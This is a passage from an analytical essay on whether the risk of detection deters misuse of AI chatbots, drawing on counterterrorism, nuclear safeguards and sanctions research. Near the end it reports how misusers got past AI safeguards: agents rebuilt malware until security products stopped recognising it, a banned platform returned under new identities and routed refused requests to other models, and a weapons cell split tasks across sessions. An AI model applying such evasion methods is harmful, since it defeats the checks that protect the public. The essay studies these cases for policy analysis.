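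The main argument against the bill is that it doesn't make anyone more likely to be caught. Suppose a scammer abroad has a 1 percent chance of conviction and expects five years in prison. Doubling the sentence adds 0.05 years to his expected punishment, or less if he discounts the later years. Raising his chance of conviction to 3 percent instead adds 0.1 years. Longer sentences would add even less for biological weapons, where the penalty can already be life in prison.

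### How soon the consequence follows

A filter can withhold an answer within seconds, and OpenAI aims to close an account immediately once it decides that the user has committed a bannable offence. Most of the delay comes before the provider notices the user or recognises how serious the case is.

In published cases, the time between misuse and legal action ranges from days to months. The Florida woman was charged with a felony four days after she allegedly wrote a threat in her Claude "diary". In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly talked to ChatGPT over two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13, 2026 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer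 denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may have taken two months to notice him, or it may have noticed him early and waited until the conversations met its threshold for reporting.

In other cases the provider acted after much of the harm was done. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them before the company banned his accounts. Some of the users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation had already received detailed answers when OpenAI banned them. Closing an account at that point prevents follow-up questions, but the user keeps the instructions already given.

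These cases probably make providers look faster than they are, because threat reports cannot include undetected misuse. Most reports also leave out the dates that would show how long each stage took. To measure celerity, outsiders would need the dates of the first prohibited request, the first flag, the reviewer's decision and the ban or referral.

Delay also lowers perceived risk. After 40 unpunished requests over two months, the man in the earlier example would lower his estimate from 30 percent to about 8 percent, even if a reviewer was already preparing to call the police.

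## Can people ready to die or go to prison for a cause be deterred?

A misuser's estimate of the risk changes what he does only if he minds being caught, and someone who is proud to go to prison may see the trial as a chance to reach an audience. In the simple model, even the threat of prison deterred a committed actor only if the chance of detection was at least 98 percent. But that actor cared only about the attack and his own punishment, and real fanatics may care about other things too.

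### Fanatics and the people around them

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) traces research on deterring terrorists to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nineteen men had willingly died to kill nearly 3,000 people, and many officials and scholars concluded that threats were useless against such enemies. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) sums up this view in three claims: terrorists are irrational, they value their political aims far above anything a state could threaten, and the state can't find them.

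The claim about values is the hardest to answer. People who spend years preparing an attack can evidently plan, and better detection makes them easier to find. But someone who values their cause above their life has little reason to fear prison, which makes them judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

The opposing view is that deterrence can help even if fanatics don't fear prison. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study of al-Qaida for the research organisation RAND, concede that deterring such people may be impossible. They prefer to speak of influence, which they would direct at everyone a terrorist group depends on, including financiers, suppliers and recruiters. A businessman who sends money to al-Qaida usually wants to keep his business and stay out of prison, so threats that mean nothing to a suicide bomber may work on him. Davis and Jenkins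 also argue that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, since someone willing to die in a successful attack may not be willing to die in a failed one.

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that allied groups can also be deterred from helping. Their example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines. It had territorial aims that the Philippine and US governments could threaten if it cooperated with al-Qaida. They might also push it into providing intelligence on al-Qaida's operatives. Attacking every armed group at once would have the opposite effect, because it would give them a common enemy.

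These arguments apply best to plots that need many people. A group that wants a chemical weapon may have to find a chemist, a supplier and someone to rent a building, and any of them might lose their nerve or talk to the police. If an AI model can replace the chemist, there is one fewer person to frighten off. A lone attacker with a capable model may have no accomplices to deter, although he probably still needs to get materials from someone.

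Davis and Jenkins also recommend placing at risk whatever terrorists hold dear, but this is hard to do decently. According to *Discouraging Terrorism*, a US National Academies panel decided that it would be irresponsible to list what terrorists value along with threats to destroy it. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* calls the claim that terrorists can't be deterred too simple, but warns that deterring them would require a harshness that conflicts with American values.

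### Hijackers and metal detectors

Aircraft hijackings allow a direct comparison between terrorists and other offenders, because both groups committed the same crime and faced the same new security measures. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed 826 attempts between 1947 and 1985 and classified 123 as terrorist because the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. Most of the other hijackers wanted money, a flight to Cuba or asylum elsewhere.

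In January and February 1973, US airports installed metal detectors, the government required police at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Dugan and colleagues studied the effect of these changes with a hazard model, which estimates how soon the next hijacking attempt follows the last one. They estimated that the rate of new non-terrorist attempts was about 63 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimated reduction for terrorist attempts was 47 percent, but it was not statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the policies had deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists.

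The numbers don't support such a sharp contrast. There were so few terrorist hijackings that the margin of error ranges from a 76 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Dugan and colleagues note that it gives only weak support to the idea that terrorists respond less.

Much of the remaining difference may be because terrorists mostly boarded planes outside the United States, where security had changed less. The new measures began in the United States, and other countries introduced metal detectors later and at different times. Only five of the terrorist hijackings in the data began at a US airport. The rate of all hijackings that began outside the United States, whatever the motive, fell by 48 percent, almost exactly the estimate for terrorists.

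The study also can't distinguish people who were deterred from people who were stopped. The official data count a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the security gate, so a man whose gun set off the metal detector isn't counted, even if nothing had deterred him. A provider would make the same mistake if it counted only the harmful answers its model gave and took a drop in that number as proof that fewer people were asking for them.

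Raising the penalty worked mainly on hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba. After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the rate of attempts to divert planes there fell by about a third, probably because the law threatened what those hijackers wanted, a free life in Cuba. The law had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. A political hijacker may not consider arrest a failure. Officially, a hijacking succeeds only if the hijacker reaches his destination and the police don't immediately arrest or kill him, a definition under which the September 11 hijackers failed.

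### When punishment brings more attacks

Punishing committed people can also increase their number. Researchers call it backlash when an attempt to suppress violence produces more of it. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) used the same kind of hazard model to test six British measures against republican groups, chiefly the Irish Republican Army (IRA), between 1969 and 1992. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk of new attacks rose after three of the measures, fell after one and did not change after the other two.

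Internment was one of the three measures that preceded a rise in attacks. From August 1971 the government detained suspects without trial, and the first arrests included many people who had no connection to the IRA. Another was criminalisation, a policy from the mid-1970s that treated paramilitary prisoners as ordinary criminals. Under the same policy, local police took over more of the army's work. In 1981 ten republican prisoners starved themselves to death to demand political status. Attacks also increased after British soldiers shot three unarmed IRA members in Gibraltar in 1988.

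The exception was Operation Motorman in 1972, when more than 30,000 troops moved into districts that republican groups had closed to the police and army. The operation resembled hot-spot policing more than harsher punishment, since soldiers on the street made attacks harder to carry out. Its success is therefore better evidence for denial than for deterrence by punishment.

Governments tend to introduce harsh measures when they expect more violence, so some of the increases might have happened anyway. The hazard model can adjust for the recent pace of attacks, but not for everything the government knew. Still, three of the harshest measures preceded increases, which would be odd if severity strongly deterred the IRA.

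Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, found a similar pattern in Israel. They compared the Israeli government's repressive and conciliatory acts between 1987 and 2004 with the number of Palestinian attacks that followed. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, repression was associated with more attacks and conciliation with fewer, especially when the acts affected the general Palestinian population. Conciliation here includes anything that makes staying out of terrorism more worthwhile. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, describes the result as evidence that rewarding people for abstaining works better than punishment.

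Cause and effect are uncertain here too, since a government may make concessions because violence is already falling. But both studies suggest that the effect of punishment depends heavily on who is punished. A curfew punishes a shopkeeper as much as a bomb maker, so it gives neither a reason to behave differently, and it may create a grievance among people who had no part in the violence.

Losing a chatbot account is far less serious than internment, and few people are likely to take up arms over it. A provider could still cause resentment by treating every question about a religion or political movement as suspicious. It would then lose the help of some of the people best placed to warn it about a dangerous member of their community.

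Even threats aimed at the armed group itself can fail repeatedly. *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* (Lieberman, 2025) lists five occasions from 2008 to 2023 when Israel failed to deter attacks by Hamas. Lieberman argues that repeated retaliation combined with strong defences can lead to a long war of attrition, which suits the weaker side because it wins by surviving. He leaves open the possibility of deterring such groups, but thinks it requires large-scale military operations, which are unlike anything an AI company could do.

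### A cost that falls on the family

The best evidence that people ready to die respond to a penalty comes from a policy that punished their relatives. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the Israeli army destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide bombers and of people it accused of helping them. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) studied all 628 of these punitive demolitions through 2005 and the 150 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks in the same period.

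Violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions, so a simple comparison between districts is misleading. Benmelech and colleagues therefore looked at changes within each of 16 districts from month to month, and adjusted for years in which violence rose or fell everywhere. An increase of one standard deviation in punitive demolitions, or about two demolitions, was followed by 11.7 percent fewer suicide attackers from that district in the next month, which is about 6 percent fewer per demolition.

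The effect was small in absolute terms. The average district produced a suicide attacker only about once every seven months, so it would take more than 100 demolitions there to prevent one. Fewer would be enough in the most violent districts, where there were more attackers to deter. Demolitions in one district had no significant effect on others. The effect also faded after a month, but if would-be attackers had simply waited a few weeks, the estimates for later months should have turned clearly positive, and they only moved towards zero.

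The army might have arrested or killed members of a terrorist cell around the time it destroyed their homes, in which case incapacitation would explain the decline. To check this, Benmelech and colleagues left out the places and months in which a demolition directly followed a suicide attack, when other military action was most intense. The result hardly changed, which they take as evidence of deterrence, although they didn't have data on every arrest.

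In the earlier model, the expected penalty from prison is ps, because the attacker suffers it only if he is caught. The demolition of his family's home is closer to c, a loss he expects whether the attack succeeds or fails, and he can't escape it by dying. This explains how severity can matter to somebody who is indifferent to his own punishment.

As Davis and Jenkins would expect, part of the decline may also have come from families who feared losing their home and turned in relatives who were not themselves deterred. Udi Shani, the general who led a military committee that opposed the demolitions for moral and other reasons, told The New Republic that most of the professionals had wanted to continue them because they had seen families turn in would-be terrorists.

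Demolitions that punished people at random seem to have had the opposite effect. In 2004 and 2005 the army also destroyed 1,172 houses, mostly in Gaza, because of their location, without accusing the residents of anything. Leaving out Rafah, where more than half of these demolitions took place, an increase of one standard deviation in them was followed by 48.7 percent more suicide attackers. With Rafah included, the estimated increase is only about 15 percent and not statistically significant. The results for curfews are firmer. Each extra day of curfew in a district was followed by about 6 percent more attackers, roughly as many as one punitive demolition prevented.

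More than 4,000 people lived in the houses that the army demolished as punishment, and most of them had presumably done nothing wrong. Human rights organisations have called the policy a war crime for this reason. An AI provider should not punish anyone's relatives, but it can sometimes inform them, as OpenAI now does with some teenagers' parents. Relatives may notice things that no reviewer can see.

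### Values without a price

Some people refuse to weigh their cause against money or comfort. Psychologists call a value sacred when the people who hold it believe they must not trade it for material goods. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), Palestinian and Israeli participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some deals added a material benefit, such as money, and others added a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred.

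Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the money increased violent opposition to the compromise, although an economist would expect it to make the deal more attractive. The symbolic concession reduced that opposition. Adding money seems to have made a painful sacrifice feel like an insulting sale. Ginges and Atran argue in a later review that people in such conflicts may act on principle rather than on the results they expect, so weighing gains and losses can't fully explain political violence or self-sacrifice.

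If this is right, a threat of punishment could harden some people in the same way, because it also gives them a material reason to abandon the cause. But the experiments don't show that a prison sentence makes a terrorist more determined. They tested offers of money, not threats, and measured what people said about hypothetical deals rather than whether anyone took part in violence.

People who won't trade away their goal still have to choose a method. Dugan and colleagues point out that terrorists often prepare their attacks with great patience. A man who would refuse any sum of money to abandon his cause may still abandon a poison he thinks will fail and use a gun instead. Deterrence by punishment is less promising against someone with a sacred value, but he can still calculate his odds of success. He may even do so more carefully, because a failed attack would waste his one chance to serve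 the cause.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the fear of a police raid

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill on a mass scale but also feared the police. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. Aum recruited scientists and built a plant in a village near Mount Fuji to produce the nerve agent sarin. Many followers had given up their families and possessions for the movement, but they could still lose the movement itself.

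At first the fear of exposure made Aum more secretive and more violent. In early 1989, while the group was seeking legal recognition as a religion, members killed a follower who wanted to leave and knew about an earlier death. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working against the group, and his wife and baby son. The police suspected Aum but did not solve the case until 1995. By then Aum had legal status as a religion, which made the authorities more hesitant to investigate it.

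Over the next few years Aum tried to make biological weapons and failed. In 1993 neighbours of one of its Tokyo buildings complained about a foul smell, but the authorities did not find the cause. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died, and the police first suspected a local man whose wife had been poisoned. Like the young offenders who got away with their crimes, Aum's leaders had good reason to lower their estimate of the risk of being caught.

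That changed on January 1, 1995, when the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police had found traces of a sarin by-product near Aum's compound. Expecting a search, Aum took apart equipment, disguised part of the plant as a place of worship and destroyed its stock of nerve agents, though one member hid a small amount of an ingredient. The article and the prospect of a raid were enough to make the group give up most of its arsenal, even though police had not yet arrested anyone for Matsumoto.

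In mid-March the leaders learned that a large raid was coming. Japanese courts later found that Asahara ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway to disrupt the investigation. Members hurriedly made sarin from the hidden ingredient, and it was impure. On March 20, five men punctured bags of the sarin on trains that converged on the government district, where the police had their headquarters. Each had a getaway driver. More than a dozen people died and thousands needed medical attention. The raids began two days later.

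Aum lost its stockpile and months of work because it feared the police, but that fear also determined when it attacked. If Aum had felt safe, it might have attacked later with more and purer sarin and killed far more people. If the police had raided the compound in January, there might have been no subway attack. In the eleven weeks between the article and the attack, Aum knew the police were close but still had the people and the means to strike.

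Much of what is known about these decisions comes from members who testified at their trials and had reasons to shift the blame to others. The order of events is clearer than the motives, and it suggests that a high perceived risk can disrupt a committed group without making it give up. It also suggests that warning such a group before anyone is ready to stop it can be dangerous. A provider gives this kind of warning when it bans a serious plotter without alerting the police.

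### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and it failed to detect a second account. In February 2026 the attacker killed eight people and then died.

The ban evidently did not deter the attacker, and it did not reliably keep this person off ChatGPT either, because they had a second account. No later punishment was possible because the attacker was dead. But the attacker's motive is unclear. This person may have acted out of despair, or for attention or revenge, rather than to die for a cause. The case shows that a ban can fail to prevent a murder, but it is poor evidence about how ideological terrorists respond to bans.

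It is equally unclear what a referral would have achieved. Police officers might have talked to the family, found grounds to remove any weapons or arranged psychiatric help. They might also have visited, found no crime and left. A visit could have frightened the attacker into giving up, or into attacking sooner, as the expected raid did with Aum. One case can't show which outcome was likely, but eight people died, and many people understandably wish the company had called the police.

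Tumbler Ridge also became known only because the attack took place. A person who drops a plan after a ban or a police visit seldom tells anyone, so these cases mostly go unreported. This makes deterrence look less effective than it is, because the public mainly sees its failures. But it also lets people who believe in deterrence claim any number of unreported successes.

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people who have talked about killing, and one of them later commits a massacre. Perhaps 20 of the 1,000 would have attacked if the provider had done nothing, and the ban deterred 19 of them. Or perhaps only one was ever going to attack, and the ban deterred nobody. The provider's records would look the same in both cases, because it could not tell the 19 who were deterred from the 980 who never intended to attack.

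## Does the risk of detection restrain states and state-backed teams?

Since a state-backed team has little to fear from a ban or from the police at home, being caught mostly hurts the officials it works for. Other governments may expose them, cut off trade or aid, or strike back. These officials can also call the team off, so they are the people to deter. They may care a good deal about sanctions, provided someone can show that the team was working for them.

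### Nuclear inspections

The best-developed system for deterring governments through detection covers nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to open their civil nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that no material has gone missing. Under paragraph 28 of the model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, these checks, known as safeguards, aim to detect any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A significant quantity is roughly what a country needs for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

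*IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) explains that governments must also believe the inspections are effective. Even then, detection may not be a meaningful risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions to follow. In deterrence theory's terms, safeguards need both a perceived risk of detection and severity of punishment.

Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game. Suppose a state decides whether to divert plutonium while the agency decides whether to inspect, and neither knows what the other will do. In this example, with invented numbers, the state gains 10 from an undetected diversion and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. The agency loses 1 by inspecting and 100 if it misses a diversion. For simplicity, an inspection always reveals a diversion in time to reverse it.

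| | Agency inspects | Agency doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | State 0, agency −1 | State 0, agency 0 |
| **State diverts** | State −40, agency −1 | State 10, agency −100 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the agency always inspects, the state complies, and the inspections then look like a waste of money. If the agency stops inspecting, the state diverts. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The state is indifferent between complying and diverting when the agency inspects with a probability p such that

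10(1 − p) − 40p = 0

which gives p = 20 percent. The agency is indifferent when the expected cost of not inspecting equals the cost of an inspection. If the state diverts with probability q, this means 100q = 1, so q = 1 percent.

If the penalty doubles to 80, the agency needs to inspect only 11 percent of the time, but the state still diverts 1 percent of the time. The agency responds to the harsher penalty by inspecting less, so in this game the increase saves money on inspections but doesn't improve compliance.

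The agency can do better by committing in advance. If it credibly promises to inspect a quarter of the time, the state always complies. A provider whose software scans every conversation has made a similar commitment, at least for the first stage of review. But the lighter the penalty, the more often the agency must inspect. With a penalty of 1 instead of 40, it would have to inspect about 91 percent of the time.

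A government that wants a bomb also has other ways to get one. It could withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice, which would alert everyone, or it could build an undeclared plant. According to the IAEA's booklet, the risk of detection should be high enough to make such a government prefer some other path over secret diversion. If the next-best path is worth 4 to the state in the example, the state leaves the inspected plutonium alone once the chance of an inspection exceeds 12 percent, but it still tries to build a bomb the other way.

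Governments have both hidden nuclear work from inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq accepted inspections in the 1980s while it worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections may have influenced how these governments pursued nuclear weapons, but they didn't make either government give up.

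It is hard to tell how many other governments have been deterred by safeguards. The IAEA concedes in another booklet that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. Most governments that agree to inspections presumably never planned to cheat, so their good record is weak evidence of what they would have done without inspectors.

### The threat of sanctions

There is better evidence that some governments hold back because of the possible consequences. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that threatening sanctions works much better than imposing them. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions a credible threat to countries seeking nuclear weapons. Miller studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using a new dataset on US sanctions, and found that sanctions had failed to stop nuclear weapons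 programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting them.

Both findings can be true because the threat of sanctions affects which governments end up under them. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States for trade or military protection, and they drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five are isolated and go ahead. The United States imposes sanctions on all five, and none stops. Anyone who looked only at these five would conclude that sanctions never work, although the threat kept the other 15 from trying.

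Perceived risk matters for states too. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) examines US policy towards Pakistan and Taiwan and concludes that a credible threat of sanctions can stop even a nuclear programme already under way, if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. Such a government is in a similar position to a chatbot user who thought nobody was watching until a warning appeared.

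Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civil nuclear programmes both attract monitoring that can reveal weapons work and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. A similar argument may apply to biology, since an institute that buys foreign equipment and publishes in foreign journals has more to lose from exposure than one that works in isolation.

Miller's statistics rest on a small number of decisions, because few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. Countries that depend on the United States also often have its military protection, which gives them less need for a bomb. Miller partly answers this objection by showing that dependent states became less likely to seek one after the sanctions laws. But nuclear exporters also agreed on stricter conditions for their sales in the 1970s, so some governments may have held back because they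 were denied what they needed, rather than because they feared punishment.

Sanctions must also end if the government complies, because otherwise it gains nothing by stopping. Miller (2019) recommends giving prompt and meaningful relief to governments that agree to a bargain. A discussion of his work by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of historians and security scholars, cites Donald Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempted presidents are to abandon a predecessor's commitments. A government that expects a later president to do this has less reason to give up its programme.

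### The Soviet biological programme

Biological weapons are also illegal, but no inspectors look for them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans their development and stockpiling. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and, at about the same time, greatly expanded its secret weapons work through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, according to a historical note in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The note cites Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, who said scientists learned the true purpose only after being promoted into an inner circle. The others didn't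 know they were working on weapons, so no threat of punishment could have deterred them, and they couldn't have exposed the programme.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year but could not prove them without access to the site, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. The British and US governments then pressed Soviet leaders in private. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

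Soviet leaders had good reason to think they were unlikely to be caught, partly because there were no inspections. But inspections like the IAEA's might not have stopped them. The IAEA's 1983 booklet points out that nuclear materials are much easier to detect and measure than bacteria. An inspector can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a plant's records, but a few living cells can grow into a large stock within days, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. If detection is that difficult, a government may also expect to explain away whatever inspectors find.

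### Tracing an attack to its sponsor

A government that has terrorists carry out an attack for it can escape retaliation only if nobody traces the attack back to it. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines how often investigators identify the group behind an attack. It uses a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

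According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lieber and Press found that the group responsible was identified after 40 percent of terrorist attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent of those that killed more than 100. The figure was 97 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press argue that identifying the group's sponsor would then be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. Of the countries that sponsor terrorism, they think only Pakistan has nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, which summarises their argument, concludes that giving terrorists a bomb would be "as suicidal as launching a nuclear strike directly".

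These figures may overstate how easily investigators would trace a secret attack. Many terrorist groups announce their attacks because they want publicity, but a group acting for a government would have good reason to stay silent. A database may name an attacker based on such an announcement or on press reports, while a president considering a nuclear response would want much stronger proof. Attacks that kill more than 100 people are also rare, so the 73 percent figure is based on far fewer cases than the size of the database suggests. Even if leaders greatly feared retaliation, a corrupt official could sell a weapon without their knowledge.

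The argument is weaker still for biological weapons. An outbreak, unlike a bombing, may look natural, and even an obvious attack can take years to solve. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A government that has seen this may think it could get away with a similar attack, and deterrence would have to change that belief.

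### Charging hackers who stay at home

State-backed hackers resemble state-backed AI users, since both can work against foreign targets from their own country. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. China did not hand them over. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies.

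The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen noticeably since mid-2014. The timing fits the indictment, but FireEye also pointed to reforms in the Chinese military and government and to wider publicity about Chinese hacking. Its count included only the intrusions it detected, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. If there was a truce, it did not last. By late 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and prosecutors charged two more Chinese men over a long hacking campaign for China's Ministry of State Security.

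Charges against Russian officers have had even less visible effect. In July 2018 the United States charged 12 members of Russian military intelligence with interfering in the 2016 presidential election. In October 2020 it charged six officers of the same service with attacks that included some on Georgia in 2019, a year after the first indictment.

Hackers and spies can still face arrest if they travel abroad. In 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who recruited insiders at aviation companies, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. China got him back in a prisoner exchange in 2024. An officer who hears of his case may avoid foreign travel, but he can continue his work from his own country.

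No study seems to have separated the effect of the indictments from that of sanctions, diplomacy and changes inside the hackers' governments. The Chinese case suggests that officials may restrain their hackers for a while when charges come with a threat to something they value, such as trade, but there is little sign that charges alone have much effect.

Exposure did not deter a Russian espionage team in Anthropic's report either. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the team to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2021 the US publicly blamed that service for a major espionage campaign and imposed sanctions on Russia. Five years later the team was using Claude to attack Ukrainian and European government targets. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised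 its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the software until it was no longer recognised, which took less human work than before.

### A banned platform that came back

The biological cases in the same report, published in September 2026, show in more detail what happens after a provider detects people who work for states. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The research was on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants planned to look for mutations that help the virus spread and evade the immune system, then infect live animals repeatedly and keep the variants that caused the worst disease. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

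Anthropic's investigators found that such requests normally came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Many were virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through US servers and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Its developer also built a fallback to a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

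Anthropic banned all the accounts it linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had hidden its users' location. It also informed other affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through partners that keep no records.

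The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, the developer ran a test with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the version failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

The ban forced the operator to replace accounts and perhaps to rebuild some of the hidden connections. The operator's method also changed, but it already had a competitor's model as a fallback before the ban. Claude's refusals therefore probably did more than the loss of accounts to push the biology work elsewhere. The operator's aim seems to have stayed the same. The chikungunya research continued to advance, and Claude helped edit papers about it. These papers described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.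 The scientists may have chosen milder wording to avoid suspicion, or their experiments may have produced weaker viruses.

The case isn't evidence that detection fails to deter weapons programmes, because it may not have involved one. Anthropic writes of the scientists in its biological cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Research of this kind can also help develop vaccines and treatments. Scientists who believe their work is legitimate may see a ban as an obstacle to get around rather than a warning that they have done something wrong.

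No one outside Anthropic is known to have verified its account. Volz reports that two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release, but he doesn't mention any examination of the underlying records. Weber spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", a much stronger claim than Anthropic makes. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't easily investigate. It has an interest in showing that it catches dangerous users, but the platform's quick return reflects poorly on it, which makes that detail easier to believe.

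Anthropic withheld the names partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This is a good reason, but withholding the names also spares their government public embarrassment. Officials who received the information in private could still complain to that government or restrict exports to the institute. Anthropic doesn't report whether any did.

Nuclear inspectors can act without proving intent. Paragraph 28 covers material diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the agency doesn't have to determine what a state did with missing material, according to an IAEA article. A state that can't account for its plutonium has broken a promise to do so, but no government has made a similar promise about its virologists' use of AI. An AI company can still ban those virologists for breaking its rules, for example by connecting from an unsupported country, but that breach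 alone gives other governments little reason to impose sanctions.

The other biological cases show similar evasion. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, using an automatically generated username and servers in the United States. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the conversations took place on two of its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks provided mainly clerical help. This is partial denial, because the researcher kept the same aim but had to pursue it with weaker models.

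In another case, a reseller with more than a dozen customers shared internet connections with a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. One customer drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block the work because the application focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that tried to deter all these users would mostly deter people with harmless projects.

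### A weapons cell in Yemen

Anthropic also describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for weapons, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Volz infers from the context that they belonged to the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran.

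Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell's members hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole plan. They clearly wanted to avoid detection, which made them more cautious but did not stop them. When a test of the rocket apparently failed, they asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

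Anthropic banned the cell's accounts and shared its findings with governments and companies. The ban took away Claude's skilled programming help, but by then the cell had built a set of simulation tools that works offline without Claude. Anthropic doesn't report that the cell returned to its service or that the weapons programmes ended.

Exposure is also a weak threat against the Houthis. They already face international sanctions, and the United States and Israel have bombed them. They resemble the isolated governments in Miller's study, which go ahead because they have little left to lose from sanctions. Tracing the work to the Houthis may help other countries intercept parts or prepare defences, but it is unlikely to make the group abandon its missiles.

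### Propaganda under a false name

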